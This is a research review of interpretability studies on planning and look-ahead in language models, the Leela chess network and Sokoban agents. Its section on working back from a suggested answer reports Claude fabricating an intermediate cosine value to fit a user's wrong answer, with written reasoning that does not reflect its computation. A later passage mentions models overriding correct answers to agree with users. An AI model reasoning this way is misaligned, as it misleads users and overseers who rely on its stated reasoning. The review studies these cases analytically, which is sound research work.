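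The steering worked only in the late layers, so the direction may partly promote "an" itself instead of representing the sound of the coming word. Hanna and Ameisen ruled out a similar explanation by freezing the other features, and a similar test would be useful here. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation. In the 70-billion-parameter model, at least, the forecast appears at an earlier layer than the one where steering begins to work, which is consistent with planning.

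### Steering answers to questions

Maar and colleagues tested the choice between "a" and "an" in the 23 models they had used for couplets. They wrote questions that suggest one of 20 nouns, and paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart". They calculated a steering direction for each pair as they had for rhymes, then added it at a single token near the end of a new question.

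Steering a question about eyes towards "heart" made "heart" more common in the answers, though still much less common than in answers to questions about hearts. In all 23 models, the steering also made "an" rarer and "a" more common. Maar and colleagues treat this as backward planning because the article comes before the noun.

The experiment has the same weakness as steering at the last word of a rhyming line, because the direction may change the model's record of the question instead of a plan for the answer. The model would still have to anticipate the noun when it reached the article, so the result is better evidence for short-range planning at the article than for early planning at the question. The measure is also loose, because it counts any answer with "a" or "an" anywhere in it, such as one that calls the heart "a muscular organ".

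A smaller experiment on Gemma-3-27B used questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". The correct answer was always 1 or 3. The results depended on the steering direction.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | Verb switched | Number switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

In the top row, the verb often changed but the number never did, so steering must have affected the verb without changing the planned answer. The bottom row is better evidence of a plan. On the question about keys, steering made the model write "is" in 93 percent of samples and "1" in 58 percent. When the researchers simply added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the changed verb can't explain the changed number. But there were only ten test questions for each answer. If the question about keys was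 one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4 percent.

### Searching for plans in Python code

The choice of an article, such as "a" or "an", depends on the next word, but code can depend on something many tokens ahead. Nainani and colleagues looked for planning over these longer distances in Gemma 2 2B, using short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark. They took the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model solved.

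Testing every feature at every position would be too expensive. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and a prompt of 100 tokens, there are about 43 million combinations. Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search in stages for each token that the model predicts:

1. As with the carrot couplet, they find a set of features that is enough to recover 60 percent of the prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000.
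2. They keep only features that promote a token the model goes on to write later, and group those at the same layer and position that promote the same token. A group has about 50 features on average.
3. They subtract each group's directions, let the model continue, and check whether the next token and some of the following ones change and the later token disappears.
4. For groups that pass, they search backward for the earliest position where the plan is active.
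5. They retest the remaining features right before the later token. Features that matter only there count as improvisation.

In one exercise, the model had to write a function that sorts a list of pairs, such as ('English', 88), by the second item in each pair. It had written `return sorted(marks` and continued with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. By default, Python sorts pairs by their first item. The added text makes Python sort by item 1 instead, which is the second item because Python counts from zero. The comma after `marks` is needed only because this sorting instruction follows it.

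Nainani and colleagues found features at "sorted" that promote the token "1", which the model writes eleven tokens later, in `x[1]`. When they subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma. The resulting function sorted by the first item and failed its tests. They conclude that the model originally wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1".

This conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. Once the model closes the bracket, the function is complete, so the intermediate tokens and the "1" disappear automatically. The three required changes therefore amount to one, from a comma to a bracket. Subtracting any features that the comma depends on could have had the same result. These features are linked to a plan because they promote "1", but the researchers report that some features pass both tests even though only one of the ten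 tokens they promote most is relevant. The evidence would be more convincing if replacing "1" with "0" in the model's activity made it write `x[0]`.

The search classified 13 of the 60 exercises as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one ambiguous case, the supposed goal was the word "for", which was already in the prompt. In others, the intervention made the model write nonsense, perhaps only because it had damaged the hidden state. The classification could also change from one token to the next within an exercise, and the researchers found no clear rule for when the model plans.

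### What instruction tuning changes

Nainani and colleagues then gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It solved all 11 that the tuned model had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned model had planned. If planning made no difference, all six failures would fall among those 13 exercises only about 1.3 percent of the time. But the exercises that involve planning may be harder for reasons unrelated to planning.

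The base model often had its own plans, but some led to wrong answers. One exercise was to find the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Both versions had features for the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features for a minus sign, and it wrote the incorrect formula $1+2(n-1)$. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model write the correct formula.

In another exercise, the program had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model's features promoted "max". Suppressing the tuned model's sorting features made it write a program that only finds the largest digit. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't create planning but helps the model select better goals. These detailed examples come from a few exercises, so they show how tuning can help but not how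 often it does.

### Working back from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a step in its written reasoning to produce a particular answer. The problem involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5. Claude can't compute this cosine directly, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes 4 when multiplied by 5. With the angle in radians, the true value is about 0.755.

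The attribution graph shows how Claude arrived at 0.8. Features for the suggested "4" and for "5" together activated features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the "8" in 0.8. The "5" features came from the problem and from Claude's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or the division moved Claude's response away from 0.8.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer to the problem Claude couldn't do, its reasoning consistently ended at the new answer, so it was working backward from the suggestion. They also tried a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute. Claude always reached the correct answer to that problem, whatever the user had suggested, so it was working forward.

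This case comes closer to look-ahead than choosing an article does, because Claude accounted for what a later step would do to the number. It also meets the requirement that an intermediate step lead to the goal. But the goal came from the user, and Nainani and colleagues would classify the case as "can't say" because the "4" was already in the prompt. Claude also didn't need to store a plan, because both the 4 and the multiplication by 5 were in the text when it reached the cosine. It could have solved "5 times what is 4?" then.

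Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and note that they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their graphs also don't show why Claude attended to the user's suggestion. Still, the example shows that a model's written reasoning can be built to fit an answer, so readers can't assume that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote.

### An early study of block-stacking

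Research on plans with several steps began with simpler methods. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem that critics had used to criticize language models. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on optimal plans. The prompt supplied the wording of each move and the correct earlier moves, so the model only had to fill in the block. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six moves, the models completed 61 and 63 percent of plans correctly.

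Men and colleagues then trained probes on 400 problems that the models had solved. At the first move, a probe on Llama-2 identified the block in the sixth move with an accuracy of 0.51, compared with about 0.17 for guessing among six colours. Accuracy was higher when the probe used hidden states from later moves, and the researchers concluded that the models look ahead, though not very far.

A probe could reach this accuracy even if the model had no plan, because the prompt gives the starting arrangement and the goal, which limit the possible last moves. The study didn't compare its probes with a predictor that reads only the prompt. The accuracy of 0.51 is also the highest the probes reached, and it was measured on about 80 test problems.

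The researchers also ran a causal test in which they blocked attention to the blocks named in earlier moves, then made one of them visible again. When only the second move was visible, the model's probability of choosing the right block for the sixth move rose by 0.24. This shows that later choices use the record of earlier moves, but not that the model prepared for later moves when it made the earlier ones. Men and colleagues argue that a greedy model, one that prepares only for the next move, wouldn't show this effect. But a greedy model also needs information about which blocks have moved, because this determines where they are now.

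### Why planning may develop piecemeal

Hanna and Ameisen propose a hypothesis that could explain why the same model plans in one task and not in another. Backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to represent a later word and also learn what that word requires of the text before it. Those requirements differ between tasks, so learning that "accountant" takes "an" doesn't help a model lead up to a rhyme. A model would therefore learn to plan only after it had exhausted simpler ways of reducing its loss, starting with common tasks that need only a simple plan. Larger models can learn more of these separate mechanisms, so planning would spread to more tasks as models grow.

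Some of the evidence fits. In Qwen-3, planning for articles and verbs is well developed at 14 billion parameters, but planning for couplets is still weak. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to answering questions, for which a different head seems important. If Nainani and colleagues' classifications are right, Gemma 2 2B, whose training data includes a lot of code, plans some of its code but improvises its couplet.

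The size at which planning appears is less clear. Qwen-3 models with under two billion parameters never chose "an", but Kim and Lee found forecasts of the next word in a Gemma model with one billion. The tasks differed. Qwen-3 had to work out a noun from its definition, while Kim and Lee kept only passages that the model already predicted correctly. Size may also matter because larger Qwen-3 models have more layers, so they may identify the noun early enough in the forward pass to have layers left for choosing the article.

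Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict the noun. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output would make it continue from its mistakes, which might encourage planning. Later training had mixed effects in their comparison of base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models. The tuned models were much better at choosing "is", but slightly worse at choosing "an". They attribute this to the training data, since instruction tuning emphasises mathematics, while the article task looks more like ordinary text.

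## Look-ahead in a chess network

A model that writes "an" before "accountant" has anticipated one word, but it hasn't had to work out what would follow from that word. Choosing a chess move often requires working out what would follow. Giving away a knight is usually a blunder, but it wins the game if the opponent has to take the knight and the next move is checkmate. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program whose neural network is a transformer. They found that in some positions the network represents a later move and depends on it to choose the present one.

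### Playing chess in one forward pass

Programs like Leela normally combine a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search uses this output to explore many continuations before choosing a move. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied only the policy network, the part that suggests moves. It receives one position and gives every legal move a probability in a single forward pass. Without search, a slightly smaller version has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

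The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so each square has its own hidden state at every layer. Attention runs in all directions, and any square can receive information from any other. The score for a move depends only on the final hidden states of two squares:

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = f(h_s) \cdot g(h_t)$$

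Here $s$ is the square the piece leaves, $t$ is the target square where it lands, and $f$ and $g$ are learned transformations. If the network keeps information about its present move on the squares involved, it might do the same for moves it could make later, which suggested looking for a plan on the squares of those later moves.

### Puzzles that reward looking ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a record of the best play that follows. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

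- A much weaker network gave none of the solver's moves more than a 10 percent chance.
- Leela gave each of the solver's moves at least a 50 percent chance.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least a 50 percent chance.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve. The second removes puzzles the network gets wrong, because it may not represent the later moves of a solution it misses. The third condition makes the opponent's reply predictable, so there is a single third move to look for.

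Only 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, passed. In 83 percent of these, compared with 47 percent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. The results therefore mostly concern difficult sacrifices that Leela gets right, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

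In the paper's main example, the black king stands in the corner on h8 with a pawn in front of it on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black can only reply by taking the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate.

### From h4 back to g6

The first experiment used activation patching between each puzzle and a slightly altered version in which Leela rejects the winning move. In the example, the two positions differ only at h6, which lies between h4 and the king. The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

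In the early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the inputs differ there. In the last layers, g6 matters most because the network uses that square's hidden state to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important, although no piece stands on it yet. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent.

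For comparison, the researchers patched the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the altered square. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50 percent to 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because the most influential square is chosen separately for each puzzle. The larger effect of patching the future move's target square is hard to explain unless that square matters because of the future move.

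In the second experiment, the researchers studied how information from h4 reaches g6. When they patched the attention heads one by one, head 12 in layer 12 stood out. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8 percent of puzzles, the largest weight was the one with which the first move's target square attends to the third move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero did much less damage. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network probably has other routes for this information as well.

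Look-ahead also requires the network to work out what the later move would do. Leela has 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of its target square. For example, if the third move put a rook on h4, the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to most other squares. The researchers left the connection to the rook's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

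For the third experiment, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's target square. It compares the hidden state of each square $y$ with that of the first move's target, $t_1$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

where $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. This has the same form as the calculation of an attention weight. After layer 12, the probe was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for probes on a network with random parameters.

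This comparison is a weak control, although it shows that the probe doesn't compute the third move entirely on its own. A trained network that never looked ahead would still represent which squares each piece attacks, and a probe could combine such facts into a good guess at the third move.

The interventions resemble tests of backward planning because information about a later move affects an earlier one, but they mostly show that damaging this information makes the network miss the right move. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers swapped "fight" for "light", Claude changed an earlier word to suit the new ending. In Filan's podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, from December 2024, Jenner said that the team had no comparable result where adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different first move. Subtracting this direction often harms Leela's play, but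 so do unrelated changes of similar size.

The effects are also generally much weaker in the 17 percent of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in head 12 matters less than its other weights combined, so this head may be specialised for sacrifices.

### Longer sequences and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the solver's third and fourth turns. A probe found the seventh move's target square more often than on a random network, but its accuracy was still low. Patching suggested that the fifth move often influences the choice of the first, depending on how the pieces meet. The table shows three kinds of five-move puzzle that all begin with a sacrifice.

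| Third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the solver then moves elsewhere | strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| The solver moves to the square where the opponent just landed | weak |

The same order held for the third move in shorter puzzles and seemed to hold for the seventh in longer ones. Head 12 in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles. Cruz concludes that the network reuses similar mechanisms at different distances. One would expect this of a general method, but the dependence on particular arrangements of captures suggests a narrower one. Head 12 mattered most when the sequence ended in checkmate, while head 17 in the same layer was more active in longer sequences without checkmate.

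To test whether the network represents more than one sequence, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the third move's target square in one sequence often raised the probability of the first move in the other. The network therefore seems to use later moves from both sequences. This is closer to search than what the original experiments found, since what follows each first move affects the choice between the two. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other. The result doesn't show a separate step in which the network compares where the two sequences lead.

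Jenner described a related test to Filan. In a few positions with two ways to begin a checkmate, disrupting either one alone left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered it. A network that represents either move as sufficient should behave this way. The team tried this only briefly and didn't publish it, because such positions are hard to find automatically.

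Evidence for look-ahead also comes from a newer and stronger Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down its MLPs and attention into features. On the same knight sacrifice, features for a rook attack were active at h4, and an attention feature in the last layer carried this information to g6. This network has different parameters, so the mechanism isn't unique to the network that Jenner and colleagues studied.

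Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7 percent on average. The network seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel, but it could use separate features to evaluate each move without looking ahead.

### Look-ahead or learned patterns

Leela may instead have learned to recognise patterns that span several moves, without working through the moves one by one, which would also explain all of these results. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

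A network could find the knight sacrifice by recognizing a pattern, without looking ahead. It could learn from many games that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8 and can't escape to g8, and a white rook can reach the h-file. At first it would also choose the move in positions where the combination fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as positions where a black knight guards h4 or a black bishop can drop back to h6 and block the rook.

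Such a network would need information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can land there safely. Patching h4 would therefore worsen its choice of move. Attention would have to carry the information to g6, and a probe could probably identify the rook's destination. So a network that relied on the pattern could produce much the same results as one that looked ahead.

The difference between pattern recognition and look-ahead may be one of degree. The narrowest version of the pattern would apply only to a king on h8, and a broader one would also cover the mirror image, with the king on a8. A still broader one would represent that the pawn in front of the king can't capture anything without exposing it. Each broader version replaces some memorised detail with a more general rule, and it isn't obvious where pattern recognition becomes look-ahead. Leela uses the same attention heads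 in many kinds of position, so it has done more than memorise individual cases. But these studies have not found a general procedure that tries a move, evaluates the resulting position and repeats.

The distinction matters most in positions unlike those in the training games. Suppose those games often include this knight sacrifice and often include bishops blocking checks, but never include a bishop blocking this particular checkmate. A network that works through the moves should find the block and reject the sacrifice, while one that relies on the pattern should play the sacrifice anyway. To run this test, researchers would have to remove every such block from the training games and train a new network.

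A second test could use the network's estimate of who is winning. Researchers would train the network to predict moves on data that includes a certain tactic, and to predict results on data that doesn't. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end should still recognise the win. That would not prove that it looks ahead, though, because the two predictions share most of the network's layers, so training on one could improve the other. Jenner and colleagues couldn't run either test because they studied a network that others had already trained.

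Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled what a network saw in training. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate the moves of Stockfish, a chess program that searches. They removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million training positions because a player in them had an unusual set of pieces, such as three queens. The network then fully solved 54.7 percent of puzzles with such sets of pieces and 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles.

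This small drop rules out simple memorisation of positions, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises patterns or looks ahead. An extra queen elsewhere on the board may leave a familiar tactic unchanged, and the researchers did not remove any tactics. Their network did worse in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960. A search works the same way from any starting position, so the weaker result in Chess960 suggests that the network depends partly on familiar arrangements.

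The difficulty of longer sequences doesn't settle the question either. Without search, the network that Lin and colleagues studied solved 99.6 percent of puzzles with a checkmate in one turn, 89.0 percent of those that took three and 70.7 percent of those that took five. A network that looks ahead should do worse on longer sequences, but so should one that relies on patterns, because long combinations vary more and it will have seen fewer close matches.

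### Solutions that the last layers override

Researchers had mostly looked for look-ahead in puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised November 2026). To see which move the network favours at an earlier layer, they switched off everything that later layers add and applied the usual output step to all 64 squares. Playing the moves favoured at each layer gives a rating that rises from about 1,000 in the middle layers to 2,268 at the final layer.

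In some puzzles, however, an earlier layer favours the correct move but the final layer does not. The table shows one example, in which Black can win by sacrificing a rook on g4. The other two moves in the table keep the game roughly level.

| After layer | Rook takes on g4 | Rook to f1 | Rook to h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 86.9% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
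| 13 | 61.0% | 16.9% | 5.0% |
| Final | 12.1% | 40.4% | 23.0% |

The researchers used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Setting the single weight in head 12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, as it had in solved ones. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

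Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead works normally in these puzzles and that something else overrides it. This is plausible for many of them, but an intermediate layer can also favour the right move without look-ahead. Early layers tend to favour captures, and some later ones favour checks. In the forgotten puzzles, 78 percent of the correct moves are captures and 77 percent are checks, so a crude bias toward such moves could sometimes find the solution. The best evidence against this as a general explanation is that 63 percent of the puzzles were still solved after the last attention step, and only the final MLP overturned the answer in those cases.

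The mistakes have a common direction. In 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure such preferences, the researchers used scores from an older version of Stockfish for properties such as king safety. If $c(s)$ is the score of a position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, a layer's preference for that property is

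$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi(m)$ is the probability that the layer gives to the move. A layer that mostly chooses moves that protect its own king gets a high value for king safety. Late layers put more weight on safety than earlier ones, which favour threats against the opponent.

The researchers then steered the network against this tendency. On ordinary positions, they calculated which change to the hidden states would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They applied the opposite change at layer 13, just before the final layer, scaled to half the usual size of the hidden states. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions helped much less.

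This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the mistakes, but weaker evidence that the network had already found the solutions. With the same steering, the network solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the separate set that no layer had solved before. Most of these puzzles reward aggressive play, so a push towards aggression can produce a correct move that the network had never favoured.

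The network's estimate of who is winning also leaves some doubt about how much it had worked out. It gave Black a 4.5 percent chance of winning before the rook sacrifice in the table, and 97.9 percent after the rook captured on g4. If the network had followed the sacrifice to its outcome, one might expect a high estimate before the capture too. But the network's move prediction and win estimate use the same final hidden states, so the last layer could have suppressed this information as well.

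Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network the wrong answer. They ran the search that normally supplies its training targets, and on average it put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. The last layer seems to apply a preference that is useful in most games to positions where it does harm. Removing that layer to fix this would lower the network's overall rating by about 600 points.

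In the newer Leela network, Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake to a single feature. White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and ranked a pawn capture higher. When the researchers deleted the feature for White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 percent. They attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence, though they examined only this one position in detail.

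A wrong output therefore doesn't show that the network failed to compute the right answer. Hanna and Ameisen found similar evidence in language models, where the largest Qwen-3 model often had features for the coming noun active even when it chose the wrong article. Sandmann and colleagues cite two studies in which language models had the correct answer in their middle layers, but later layers replaced it because of false examples or a tendency to agree with the user. So a failed rhyme or an invalid plan is weak evidence that a model never represented a better one, and finding the right plan inside a model isn't enough to predict what it will write.

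### What carries over to language models

Leela shows that a transformer can use information about a move two turns away within one forward pass. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't rule out look-ahead, though it probably limits how far ahead a network can look. The mechanism may not carry over to language models, because look-ahead is easier in chess in several ways.

Every future move has a target square on the board, so researchers knew where to look for it in the network. A word that a language model has not yet written has no token position, so if the model represents the word, it must do so at an existing token, such as a line break, and researchers have to find out which one. Leela's squares can also exchange information in both directions at every layer, whereas a language model can only pass information to later tokens.

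Leela also doesn't have to store its plan between moves. After the opponent takes the knight, the version that Jenner and colleagues used receives only the new position, with no record of earlier ones, so it has to compute the rook move from scratch. The chess experiments therefore can't show whether a network keeps a plan over time, as a language model might keep a planned rhyme from the line break to the end of the next line.

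Training may be the most important difference between this network and language models. An earlier Leela network produced games using search, and developers trained this one to predict how often the search had explored each move. The search spends much of its time on a sacrifice that wins two turns later, so training directly rewards the network for choosing it. Ordinary text contains the results of human planning but rarely shows so clearly which first step leads to a good outcome. Jenner told Filan that planning in language models could look quite different and would be much harder to study.

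Reasoning models are closer to Leela in this respect, because they learn from the results of a kind of search. Sandmann and colleagues point out that developers sample several chains of reasoning for a problem, check the final answers and make the tokens in successful chains more likely. However, Leela's search can find a good move that the network underrates, because it evaluates the positions that follow. A reasoning model that almost never samples the right approach gets no successful chain to learn from, so a habit like Leela's excessive caution could be harder to correct.

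## Plans in Sokoban agents and small path-finding transformers

The chess studies found no general procedure that tries a move, evaluates the result and repeats. Researchers have traced much more of the computation in two smaller networks, one that learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards and a transformer that learned to find paths through trees by predicting the next token.

### The Sokoban agent

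In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. So it helps to know where every box will go before moving the first.

Bush and colleagues studied a DRC agent, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training was model-free, meaning that its developers gave it neither a planner nor a model of how the game responds to moves. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries its hidden states from one step to the next. Before each move, it runs through its three layers three times, with each run called a tick.

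Like the chess network, the agent has a separate hidden state for every square, but only the agent can store a plan between moves and change it later.

### Plans that form and change

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. The probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself, but that baseline is weak because a linear probe can't work out a route from a few squares of the board. The evidence that these representations are plans therefore comes mainly from what follows.

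When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes often grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the agent first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box was heading for.

These revisions suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, as Bush and colleagues' definition of planning requires. The examples are only illustrations, but a measurement across 1,000 episodes supports them. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

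### Changing the route

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's "never" direction to the hidden states along the short route. They also added the direction that leads into the long route at its first square. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random directions of similar size instead.

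| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random directions | Box's route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers specified only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This is good evidence that it acts on the plans the probes detect.

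These were 200 simple, handmade levels of each type. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar agent and tested it on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing the hidden state redirected a box as intended in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure was 82.5 percent when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

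Many of the failures were pushes that would have left the box stuck. The agent may have rejected these pushes because of where they led, which would mean it was evaluating them. But the researchers changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the stored plan still contradicted the change, which could also explain the failures.

Changing the agent's own direction worked in 7.1 percent of cases, far less often than in the handmade levels. This is probably because the information matters only while the agent is walking without a box, which it did for much of the route in the handmade levels.

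### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra thinking steps at the start raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, with larger gains on harder levels. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. Bush and colleagues compared versions of their agent saved during training and found that it began to benefit from thinking time at about the stage when probes could read its plans well.

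The agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Its plans were worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster during the circle than at other times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for 30 or more steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

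Training can teach the agent to delay because finishing a level earns 10 points, which makes a short delay worthwhile if it prevents a push that would make the level unsolvable. Next-token training gives a model no such incentive, because waiting can't improve its score. The Sokoban results are therefore more relevant to language models trained by reinforcement learning on whole answers than to those trained only to predict text.

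### How routes grow and how dead ends disappear

AI agents have since repeated some of this research. Du and Chung (*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, 2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it forms internal plans. The group had no access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper, which Chung also co-wrote. On average, the group recovered 75.8 percent of that paper's 11 main findings and did better on probes than on interventions. It did not discover that the Sokoban agent's planned routes grow from both ends.

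More direct evidence for that finding comes from the network's weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. Across its three layers, the network has 96 numbers, called channels, for each square. One channel, for instance, is high on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

The researchers identified 59 channels that store routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen route channels.

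The network updates these channels with convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every square and pass information between neighbouring squares. A route develops as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets mark the first few squares of possible routes.
2. Other filters extend each route by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Going straight has more weight than turning.
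3. Walls produce negative values, which stop a route from growing through them. The same filters carry these values back along the route and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

In one level, a route growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall and weakened the choice made at the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and tried to continue it through the wall.

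They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a route had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85.1 percent of the time in channels for distant moves, and 48.9 percent of the time in channels for moves within about the next ten steps. Negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other uses, such as settling competition between directions. This is the clearest case so far of a network dropping a plan because of where it leads.

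The network's evaluation is crude, though. The researchers set up a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route in place. It chose the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to prefer whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is normally the shortest because routes grow at a fixed speed. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the agent assigns a value to each complete plan and picks the best. They found none, but had low confidence in this result.

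The main mechanisms also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting points. Parts of the procedure remain unexplained, such as what makes the network switch from one box to another when it does. The procedure also depends heavily on the grid, so a language model would have to plan by some other mechanism.

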